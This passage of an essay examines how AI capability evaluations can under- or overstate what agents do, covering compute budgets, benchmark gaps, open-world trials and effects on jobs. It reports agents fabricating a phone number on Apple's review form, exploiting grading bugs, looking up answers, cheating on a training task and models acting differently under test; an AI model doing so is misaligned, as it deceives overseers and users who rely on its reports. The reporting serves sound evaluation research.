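The most direct challenge to the claim that limits on computing budgets lower measured capability comes from Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. They built General AgentBench, a benchmark that mixes search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and tested ten models on it. To study longer runs, they told agents that were about to finish to keep working until the record of their work reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and on some tasks it fell from the start. Agents sometimes lost correct answers they had found in shorter runs.

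These results conflict with AISI's less than they seem to, mainly because the two groups score tasks differently. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved once any submission is right, so their curves cannot fall as the budget grows. Li and colleagues score the agent's final answer, so a longer run can lower the score. The first method better describes an attacker who can stop as soon as the break-in works, and the second better describes a user who gets one final report.

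The budgets are also hard to compare. Li and colleagues measured the length of the record, which in one of their examples went from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, while AISI counts all the tokens a model reads and writes. If a record grows by 2,000 tokens a turn and the model rereads the whole record each time, it has read about 4 million tokens by the time the record reaches 128,000, which is still far below 50 million. Li and colleagues also left out methods that compress the record, which AISI relied on for its longest runs. They did have two models summarise their progress before each turn, but performance still levelled off.

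AISI thinks that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing. This fits most of the results on both sides. It also means that a plateau in medical conversations is weak evidence of a plateau in hacking.

### Knowing which answer is right

In one of the June study's two conditions, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash can't provide that feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain over the typical budget was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. On FrontierMath, the gains were nearly the same, at 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without it.

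Scoring was generous even in the condition without feedback, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

On HealthBench, longer attempts hardly helped, but splitting the same total token budget into ten separate attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. The plateau was therefore partly a result of spending the tokens on a single attempt. A patient would still have to know which of the ten answers to trust, a problem Li and colleagues call the verification gap. In their tests, going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct solution by about half, but the agents often failed to pick a correct one.

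The objection is weaker for hacking. In both of the June study's hacking benchmarks, the model received confirmation when it had succeeded, but an attacker can usually check that anyway. The same is true of much programming. Although results that depend on feedback are a poor guide to how useful a model is to a patient, they are a fairly good guide to what it could do for a criminal.

### What real users can spend

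In March, the average run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost only around $10, which almost any attacker could afford. A test with an enormous budget could measure abilities that no user would ever pay for, but AISI's limit is not that high.

For much larger budgets, it matters why the agent is using more tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates cases where the task is bigger from cases where the agent needs more computation relative to what a human would cost for the same task. If an agent costs 2% as much as a human on both an hour-long task and a week-long one, the longer run costs more in total but saves the same proportion. Spending becomes hard to justify only when the agent's cost approaches the human's. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, though its charts illustrating the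 idea use made-up data.

According to *metrics of model ability*, agents tend to do better than humans on small budgets but worse on large ones. A well-funded group might therefore get more from hiring another expert than from buying another billion tokens, if it can find an expert willing to do the work.

McFadyen and colleagues note that the low-budget end of the curve is also useful because it indicates what people with few resources could do. As token prices fall, these people can move further along the same curve even if no new model is released.

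## What standard tests leave out, and what real-world trials find

Evaluators also miss capabilities when no test calls for them, or when something incidental in the test environment, such as a login screen, stops the agent. A bigger token budget can't reveal the capability in the first case and does little to help in the second.

### Capabilities nobody tested for

The Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act turns the Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models into concrete commitments. It lists 13 capabilities that bear on large-scale risks, such as offensive hacking and evading human oversight, and nine tendencies, such as making up facts. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in popular benchmarks test for each.

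The researchers went through public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They picked five of these and added Humanity's Last Exam as an example of a newer one. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, more than half of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, noting every capability and tendency that each question tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the full set.

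| Capability named in the Code of Practice | Questions that test for it |
|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of data, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
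| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| AI research and development | 0 |

By comparison, more than 100,000 questions counted as tests of the tendency to make things up, mostly because any wrong answer to a factual question qualified as making something up. The largest number in the table, 9,502, is also misleading because most of those questions only describe a diagram or picture in words, so a model that can't process images could answer them.

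The choice of benchmarks made the zeros likely. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of coding and mathematics, although programming skill matters for both hacking and AI research. They also left out SecureBio, a source of biosecurity tests that appears in their own list of what OpenAI and Anthropic use, and the confidential evaluations that companies commission from groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They say they wanted to compare the Code's requirements with the evidence companies offer in public, and that confidential tests do nothing for public accountability. Those are fair reasons, but the exclusions mean the study can't establish that nobody tests for these capabilities.

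The hand-labelled sample was also too small to check the rarest categories. If only 31 of 194,955 questions concern hacking, a random sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 of them on average, so the experts' labels are almost no help in judging how well Gemini spots such questions. Gemini may have missed some, but a few dozen more would hardly matter, because a quiz is a poor way to find out whether an agent can hide its actions from the people supervising it.

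For AI research, suitable tests existed before the study. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including MLE-Bench, which enters agents in 75 past data-science competitions, and RE-Bench, which gives them seven research-engineering problems. Newer ones include PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models further, and MLS-Bench, where they try to improve machine-learning methods. The list also includes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent project in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the best-scoring versions are kept. This comes close to the self-improvement category in the Code.

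All of these tests are scored automatically, so they cover only the parts of research where success can be measured with a number. None requires an agent to decide which hypothesis is worth pursuing or to recognise that a whole approach has failed.

Coverage of everyday computer work has improved too. ShellBench, released in November 2026, has 100 tasks that agents carry out among emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that even agents built on the leading models fail to complete about four tasks in ten. That figure measures typical performance, and it may be a poor guide to what the same agents could do with more time and some help.

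### When the environment blocks the agent

Besides CAPTCHAs and request limits, a malfunctioning button can stop an agent, and so can the model's refusal to do one step of a harmless job. Such obstacles can distort whole benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues note that scores on web-browsing tests have depended on how often the agents ran into CAPTCHAs. With hundreds of tasks, nobody can watch each run and clear the obstacles, so the benchmark counts the blocked runs as failures.

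Designers can repair a benchmark, but a new version may take months, and they must then rerun older models to keep the scores comparable. They discover many faults only when a more capable model does something they didn't expect. Some faults raise scores instead of lowering them. Agents have looked up answers online, exploited bugs in the grading, and written code that passed every test but that the software's maintainers would have rejected. As agents improve, designers have to build more elaborate imitations of the real world, and it may eventually be easier to test agents in the real world itself.

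### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues' alternative is to give an agent a long, real task once or a few times and study closely what it does. They call this an open-world evaluation and describe it along five dimensions:

- **Openness.** The agent deals with live users, services or platforms rather than a sandbox, which is a sealed-off test environment.
- **Complexity and duration.** The task has many interdependent steps and would take a person days or weeks.
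- **Number of tasks.** There is only one, or few enough for evaluators to inspect each in detail.
- **Human intervention.** People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- **Method of evaluation.** Evaluators rely mainly on reading the agent's logs, the record of everything it did, rather than on an average score.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five criteria to count. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of AI agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The agents worked in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues still count the project because it was a single long task that people monitored and judged by its substance.

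Their case for such trials depends on the difference between average and best-case performance. Measuring an average takes many tasks, which leaves little money for each one (Carlini's compiler alone cost about $20,000). But early warning of a new capability requires knowing what an agent can do given ample resources and help with incidental obstacles. Best-case results matter less when users couldn't recreate the favourable conditions, so evaluators have to record those conditions.

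Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten earlier trials and found mixed results. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in one place for about 80 hours while playing the children's game *Pokémon Red*. A year later, Carlini's agents produced a compiler that could compile the Linux operating system, but once the code reached around 100,000 lines, their bug fixes began to break things that had worked. A Claude agent that ran a small office shop lost money at first and later made a weekly profit, but journalists still talked it into giving away its stock. Agents were much weaker with screens than with text, and by one estimate the tasks they could manage by looking and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter.

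Almost every published trial lacked something readers need to interpret it, such as a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, or public logs. Kapoor and colleagues set up a project called CRUX to run such trials regularly and supply what was missing.

### An agent publishes an iPhone app

In the first CRUX experiment, the researchers had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They cared more about the paperwork than the programming, which benchmarks already test. The agent had to obtain security certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's compliance forms and respond to Apple's reviewers. People set up the developer account and started the public release, as Apple requires.

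The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a freely available scaffold. It had its own virtual Mac, with accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer service. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 of computation. The researchers did two dry runs to find faults in the setup, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple with test apps.

The researchers also told the agent that they were evaluating it. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, but the researchers reasoned that this mostly threatens tests of how a model chooses to behave. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, even if it knew it was being tested. Telling the agent also let them explain that it could hand over CAPTCHAs without penalty, so that it wouldn't keep trying to solve them alone.

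In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed the forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were unrelated to the agent's ability. One followed a scaffold crash, and the other three resulted from Apple's rules, including a block that stops software from approving its own two-factor login requests. The agent caused the fifth when it lost track of where to find the developer account's login details and requested help. After a researcher prompted it, the agent searched its files, found a stored access key and continued without logging in. A benchmark that ended the run at the first login request would have recorded a failure.

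The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of the scaffold's usual 30. Partway through the wait, without being told to, the agent passed the checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

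The researchers found in the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form. It had asked for help with the login details, so it could have asked for a number too. They suspect their instructions contributed, because they had told the agent they would count avoidable requests for help. Apple's reviewers approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and one of its App Store screenshots had obvious formatting errors, so approval is weak evidence of quality.

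### The warning about mass submissions

Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's security team about the result four weeks before they published it. They were concerned about spam, and in the essay version of their paper they warn that app stores might soon see thousands of apps submitted by agents. At $25 each, a thousand submissions would cost $25,000, and checking for replies once a day would add little to that. Most of the eight hours of setup would not need to be repeated. The two steps that Apple reserves for people would slow a spammer down, though neither needs any skill.

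When Kapoor and colleagues published in May 2026, they could point to an apparent slowdown in App Store reviews, possibly because more people were using AI to write apps. New releases remained well below their 2016 peak. These observations predate the warning, so they can't confirm it. Reviews could also slow because people build apps with AI's help and submit the apps themselves, without agents doing the whole job.

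Government offices provide better evidence that people submit more when submitting is easier. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI causing a surge in applications, complaints or claims. Some German social courts saw their caseload rise by 55% in 2025 and blame the increase largely on AI-generated claims. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-written ones.

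Most of these surges seem to come from people using chatbots to write text with little effort, so they aren't evidence of autonomous agents at work. AI may not explain all of the surges. Schmitz and colleagues plotted figures for 12 services, only some of which began to see a surge around the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The researchers expect governments to be able to stop most flooding, but the quickest remedy is to charge fees or add other hurdles, which also keeps out people with genuine claims. Apple faces a similar choice, since stricter checks would burden honest developers too.

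### Two research papers, both rejected

CRUX aims to run a new experiment every one to two months, according to Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026). In July 2026, the project published a test of whether agents can do AI research, one of the capabilities for which Prandi and colleagues had found no questions.

Kirgis and colleagues found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. They gave an agent the main question of each paper and asked it to write its own paper. One or more of the original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other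 was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model expects.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model usage, and a separate budget for experiments. The graders gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to repair only one technical problem, a bug in the scaffold. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The group's forecast for the research itself was closer, with a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept".

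The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but both agents ran into trouble afterwards. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changes in data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which its grader called "a huge leap". Both agents regularly sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and each finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

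That last detail matters for the argument about budgets because extra tokens can't help an agent that doesn't use the ones it has. The researchers also doubt that more time would have changed the result. They did find that more reasoning helped, since the literature reviews and the writing were much worse in trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off.

To check whether the scaffold had caused the poor result, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little to test the best one properly. It used real data, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it also made no new contribution.

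A failed trial is still weak evidence of inability. If the two main runs had been independent attempts at similar tasks, two failures would rule out only a success rate above 78%, by the same calculation that gave 45% for five failures. The logs and reviews strengthen the evidence considerably, because they show papers that fell far short, with similar faults each time. But the scaffold's bug forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's working memory. The researchers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. Stronger models have come out since, and the results provide little evidence of what they can do.

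Graders who know that an AI wrote a paper, and who have already answered the question in their own way, may also be harsh. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but think the papers were bad enough that it made no difference. They have released the reviews, and the detailed logs for one of the two tasks, so that others can judge. Blind review has its own problems. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that gets in.

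This experiment does more to prevent overestimating agents' capabilities than underestimating them. Agents have beaten human experts on automatically scored research tasks, so someone who saw only those results might expect agents to take over whole research projects. The earlier app experiment succeeded with a similar setup and an older model. Kirgis and colleagues take the contrast to mean that agents handle engineering much better than open-ended research, which is plausible but rests on three tasks.

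### What a single trial can prove

These evaluations use tiny samples. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a large sample is necessary for estimating an average but not for showing that something is possible. This is true, but one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even 5% might be good enough for a spammer who loses $25 on each failed submission, since each app that gets through would cost about $500. A small business that wants to publish one app would want to know much more about the success rate.

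The same problem affects what people can conclude about reliability. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for a given budget, or over many attempts, wherever evaluators can. Benchmarks are better suited to measuring these rates. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which grades agents on the records they leave behind instead of on their own reports, and checks whether they can succeed 20 times in a row. An agent that succeeds on 95% of independent attempts has only a 36% chance of 20 straight successes. An agent could therefore fail this test badly and still be capable enough to worry app store operators.

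Other researchers can't cleanly repeat an open-world evaluation. Apple's reviewers and rules change, and a future agent may find a description of the original experiment online and learn from it. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because they think standardisation is partly why benchmarks differ from real conditions. They publish their logs so that outsiders can check whether the agent did what the paper says. The logs don't show whether it would do so again, and they can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even careful readers will miss things.

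It can also be hard to tell how much credit belongs to the agent. In one of the earlier trials, researchers asked agents to train a small model to work like a general-purpose computer. Agents working alone cheated, while one that had human guidance succeeded, so a report that left out the guidance would have been seriously misleading. CRUX therefore records when, why and how people step in, but dividing the credit still takes judgement. Kapoor and colleagues classed the scaffold's crash as an infrastructure problem, and admit that others might not. For preparedness, the exact division of credit often matters less than whether the help was easy to provide, and anyone who wants to flood an app store can restart a crashed program.

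The researchers' expectations may also influence the results, since they choose the task, design the setup and interpret the logs. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement, and their result supports that doubt. They collected predictions in advance, reported their disagreements about why the agents failed, and want people with other views to run similar trials. More teams could also test more tasks. CRUX runs one experiment every month or two, which limits it to six to twelve tasks a year, and researchers still have to identify the right tasks to test.

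## How a missed capability hides effects on work and public life

Whether agents that can publish iPhone apps will flood the App Store depends on how many people have them submit apps and on how Apple responds. Capability is what a system can do, and use is what people have it do and how often. An effect is what changes in society as a result, such as fewer vacancies for junior staff or longer waits at a court.

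Use can fall well short of capability. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of US workers and found adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers used AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers used it. Ratings of how much of a job AI could in principle help with explained only part of the difference.

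Widespread use of AI can also have little effect. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI and executives reported almost no net change in employment over the previous three years. AI can even have an effect before it is used, because an employer who expects it to do a job next year may stop hiring for that job now.

Predicting effects from capabilities is therefore difficult, and the methods are immature. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It lists frameworks that connect AI capabilities to effects on society among the work that still needs doing.

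### What tests for catastrophe leave out

The thresholds in developers' safety frameworks mostly concern disasters, such as a biological attack. A model can stay below all of them and still change schools, fraud, elections and jobs. A school deciding whether to keep take-home essays needs to know whether a free chatbot can write a passable one. The police need to know how much it costs to produce a thousand convincing scam messages. Election officials need to know how many voters ask chatbots about voting and how often the answers are wrong.

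These questions are about typical performance, price and numbers of users, whereas tests for catastrophic risks measure the best a system can do in expert hands. Ordinary chatbots were enough to produce the wave of AI-written claims in German courts. A result of "no dangerous capabilities found" therefore doesn't mean there is little to prepare for, because the tests weren't designed to assess effects like these.

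### From a low score to a plan

Suppose a labour ministry has to set a three-year budget for retraining. An evaluator has run agents on a set of office tasks, with one scaffold and a small token budget, and most attempts failed. A news story reports the success rate and leaves out the conditions. An official takes the rate as the share of office work that AI can do, then as the share of jobs at risk, and assumes it will stay about the same until the next budget, so the ministry pays for the same courses as last year.

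Only the first error in this chain is a missed capability. Even with a perfect test, the official would have treated a measure of capability as a measure of effect, and this year's result as a forecast for the next three years.

A school system can make the same mistake over exams. If officials read that models fail at advanced physics and so keep coursework in a two-year course, students will have access to models two years newer by the time they finish it. A platform that bases its spam defences on how many posts or apps people can produce by hand will have too few reviewers once agents can submit them. However, it can probably change its filters faster than a school system can change a syllabus.

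### Two measures of paid work

Paid work is the best place to check how well evaluations predict AI's effects, because researchers have built tests specifically for it. Two appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, and their results seem to contradict each other.

For *GDPval*, a project at OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Other experts in each occupation then compared each AI model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the experts judged 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better.

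For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, including animations, building designs and video games, and gave AI agents the same instructions and files. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The projects it completed successfully were cheaper than average and made up 1.2% of the total value.

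| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Professionals in 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, of which experts graded 220 for the results | 240 projects |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Best first result | 47.6% | 2.5% |

A minister who read only the first study might have expected AI to replace office workers within a year or two, while one who read only the second could have put the subject off until the next parliament. People would remember the 2.5% figure from the second study, even though Mazeika and colleagues did warn that the agents were steadily improving relative to one another.

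Much of the difference comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and all the necessary files, and exclude work that depends on talking to colleagues, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less context, it did worse. The freelance projects are longer and include video and 3D design. Agents did poorly on those but better on sound. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%.

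Both studies also gave reasons to think the agents could have done better. In GDPval, black squares spoiled more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced. With a general instruction to check its work carefully, GPT-5 produced none of these squares, and the share of comparisons it won rose by 5 percentage points. Any user could have written that instruction, so the lower score understated what GPT-5 could do.

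The Remote Labor Index gave no credit for work that a freelancer could have finished with a few corrections. It also left out back-end programming, which is difficult to judge on a web-based platform, although agents were already relatively good at writing code. Mazeika and colleagues audited every submission marked as a success, which could catch false successes but not work wrongly marked as a failure.

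### How the first results held up

GDPval's first score soon understated what AI could do. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-5.2 model had matched or beaten professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. Later scores take some care to interpret because people now commonly report a version of the test that uses an AI grader, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71%.

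The same benchmark would have led to the opposite error about employment. A reader who used its 47.6% figure to forecast job losses would have predicted far more of them than the executives in Orrell's summary reported.

The Remote Labor Index also seems to have been a poor guide to how long its result would last. By November 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), an analyst's essay that discusses the index, described AI as already completing entire remote projects without help. That claim is less precise than a new success rate, since an agent can complete some projects and still fail most of them.

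In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to use AI to automate tasks from his own job. It failed them all, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were scoring an average of 65% on a larger set of Epoch's tasks. The new set gives partial credit, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The later scores still suggest that a plan based on February's failures would have needed revising within the year.

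### Developers who thought AI made them faster

METR's 2025 trial directly measured how AI affected programmers' speed. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

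A policymaker reading METR's study in July 2025 could fairly have concluded that AI was not yet speeding up skilled programmers on familiar code. It would have been a mistake to conclude that AI couldn't program well or that programmers had nothing to prepare for, because METR had studied a small group of people who already knew their projects well and were using the tools of early 2025.

In February 2026, METR described a second trial with newer tools. The raw estimates suggested a speed-up, though the margins of error included no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because some developers had declined to take part or had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The developers who benefited most were thus the most likely to be missing from the data. The first trial may have been right about early 2025, but it was a poor basis for plans for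 2026.

### What happened to hiring

Employers can need fewer people long before an agent can do a whole job alone. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, compared 34.8 million US job postings with data on AI agent use. He estimated each public company's exposure to agents by measuring how closely its share price moved with agents' weekly token use. He then checked whether the more exposed companies later advertised fewer jobs.

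An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, a typical difference between companies, predicted 2.11% lower growth in job postings over six months and 3.20% over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, which made agents considerably more capable, the six-month figure was 4.73%. The lower growth was mostly in non-senior jobs, and Tsyvinski found no statistically significant change for senior ones.

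These figures compare companies with one another, so they don't mean that US hiring as a whole fell by 4.73%. Share prices also reflect what investors believe about AI, and the exposed companies may have cut hiring for other reasons. But the result fits what managers have said. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use its Claude models, who described few layoffs but less hiring. These companies are not a random sample, and Anthropic has an interest in the subject.

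Claude Code 2.0 came out in September 2025, shortly before the Remote Labor Index. If Tsyvinski is right, exposed companies were cutting junior vacancies while agents were failing 97.5% of the index's freelance projects. Both can be true, because an agent that does a quarter of a junior employee's work can't do the whole job but may still let a team of five manage with four. The ministry in the earlier example could have read the index correctly and still been unprepared for school leavers finding fewer junior vacancies.

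### Whether the public is misinformed

The best available survey gives little sign that people underestimate what AI can do, as they would if low scores misled them. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked US adults and Anthropic staff when AI could do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary of the study, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

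Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

The gap may be slightly wider than these figures show. According to Park, between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. The 39% therefore corresponds to between 31% and 34% of all the adults surveyed. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

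Agreement about the present doesn't prove that either group is right. Anthropic's staff see the newest models before anyone else, but they also have reasons to believe in what they are building. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of them said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. METR's trial gives some reason to doubt such self-reports. Sacher and colleagues think the two groups expect different things mainly because they have had different experiences with AI. The numbers fit that explanation, but they would also fit overconfidence among the staff.

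The public is not complacent either. An economic model based on each person's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030 for the median US adult, about twice the usual rate, and 17.1% for the median staff member. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

Other surveys also find worry about AI. In Anthropic (2026), a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64% feared that AI would eliminate jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a poll of more than 7,300 adults. Those who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 percentage points, but pessimists outnumbered optimists by 30 points on whether it would create more jobs. Eileen Yam, Pew Research Center's director of science and society research, told Wiblin in a 2025 interview that Pew's surveys found the public much more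 apprehensive than AI experts.

Many people already expect disruption from AI, which makes it harder to claim that missed capabilities leave them unprepared. But they lack detail. A student can't tell from a general fear of job losses which course to avoid, and a ministry can't tell which workers to retrain first. Better evaluations could supply some of that detail, but they probably wouldn't change the public mood much.

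These surveys cover the public and one company's staff, but not the officials who set exam rules and retraining budgets. Turobov (2025), in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, worries that policymakers make the opposite error and take high benchmark scores as proof that AI is ready for sensitive government work. His example is a model that, on largely procedural grounds, recommended rejecting Britain's compensation scheme for victims of infected blood. That illustrates the danger of trusting such a model, but it isn't evidence of what officials thought.

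Businesses have left a better record, because the US Census Bureau has asked them to predict their own use of AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares those predictions with what the businesses did from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than they expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their predictions. People who make decisions about AI can evidently overestimate or underestimate its adoption, and can also learn to predict it better.

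### Whether slow adoption makes a miss cheap

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did, because a new capability has no economic effect until companies have built products around it, changed how people work and dealt with regulation. If those steps take years, a ministry that learns of the capability six months late has lost only a small part of the time it had to prepare.

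Usage figures give them some support. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared. Most organisations are still a long way from handing whole jobs to agents.

One reply is that slow adoption gives people time to prepare only if they know what is coming. A ministry that doesn't believe agents can do bookkeeping won't retrain bookkeepers in the years before they lose work. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept this, since both helped write the paper on open-world evaluations, which recommends such tests partly to give institutions more time to prepare.

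When businesses adopt AI slowly, officials should be able to respond to many changes by watching adoption, without relying on capability tests. But this depends on watching the right kind of use. Tsyvinski found that companies' exposure to AI use in general had no significant relation to later job postings once he accounted for their exposure to agents. An official who followed only the share of workers using AI each week could have missed the change in junior hiring.

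Adoption can also be fast. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Over the same period, junior jobs made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Even there, people slowed things down, because reading everything their agents produced would have taken non-technical staff half their working week. An AI company is about as favourable a setting as exists, so adoption is probably slower in most workplaces.

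Individuals can start using AI without a company's permission. A survey cited by Brookings found that 39.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release. A student can immediately use it to write an essay, or a claimant to write a legal letter, and the school or court gets the extra work whether or not it has adopted AI.

The slow-adoption argument is strongest for jobs inside large organisations and much weaker for schools, courts and platforms. Kapoor and Narayanan, who make the argument, do not apply it to deliberate misuse. They write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology, and they put the gap between the most advanced models and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

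## What is lost when a warning comes late

A capability usually takes time to spread from the most advanced systems to everyone else. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls that time an "adaptation buffer". The first system to reach a capability is expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls fast. Toner notes that a task that at first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. To keep the capability from criminals indefinitely, a government would have to watch more and more people and machines. Toner would rather slow the spread a little and use the time to make society harder to hurt.

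### How much of the buffer remains

People can't make use of the buffer until they know it has begun. The detection lag is the time between a system gaining a capability and an evaluation showing it. The lead time is what remains for preparation after that:

lead time = adaptation buffer − detection lag

Suppose the best closed model gains a hacking skill in January, and anyone can download an equally skilled model in July, a buffer of six months. If an evaluation shows the skill in March, defenders have a lead time of four months to prepare. If evaluators miss it until September, the lead time is minus two months, because attackers have had the skill for two months before defenders learn of it.

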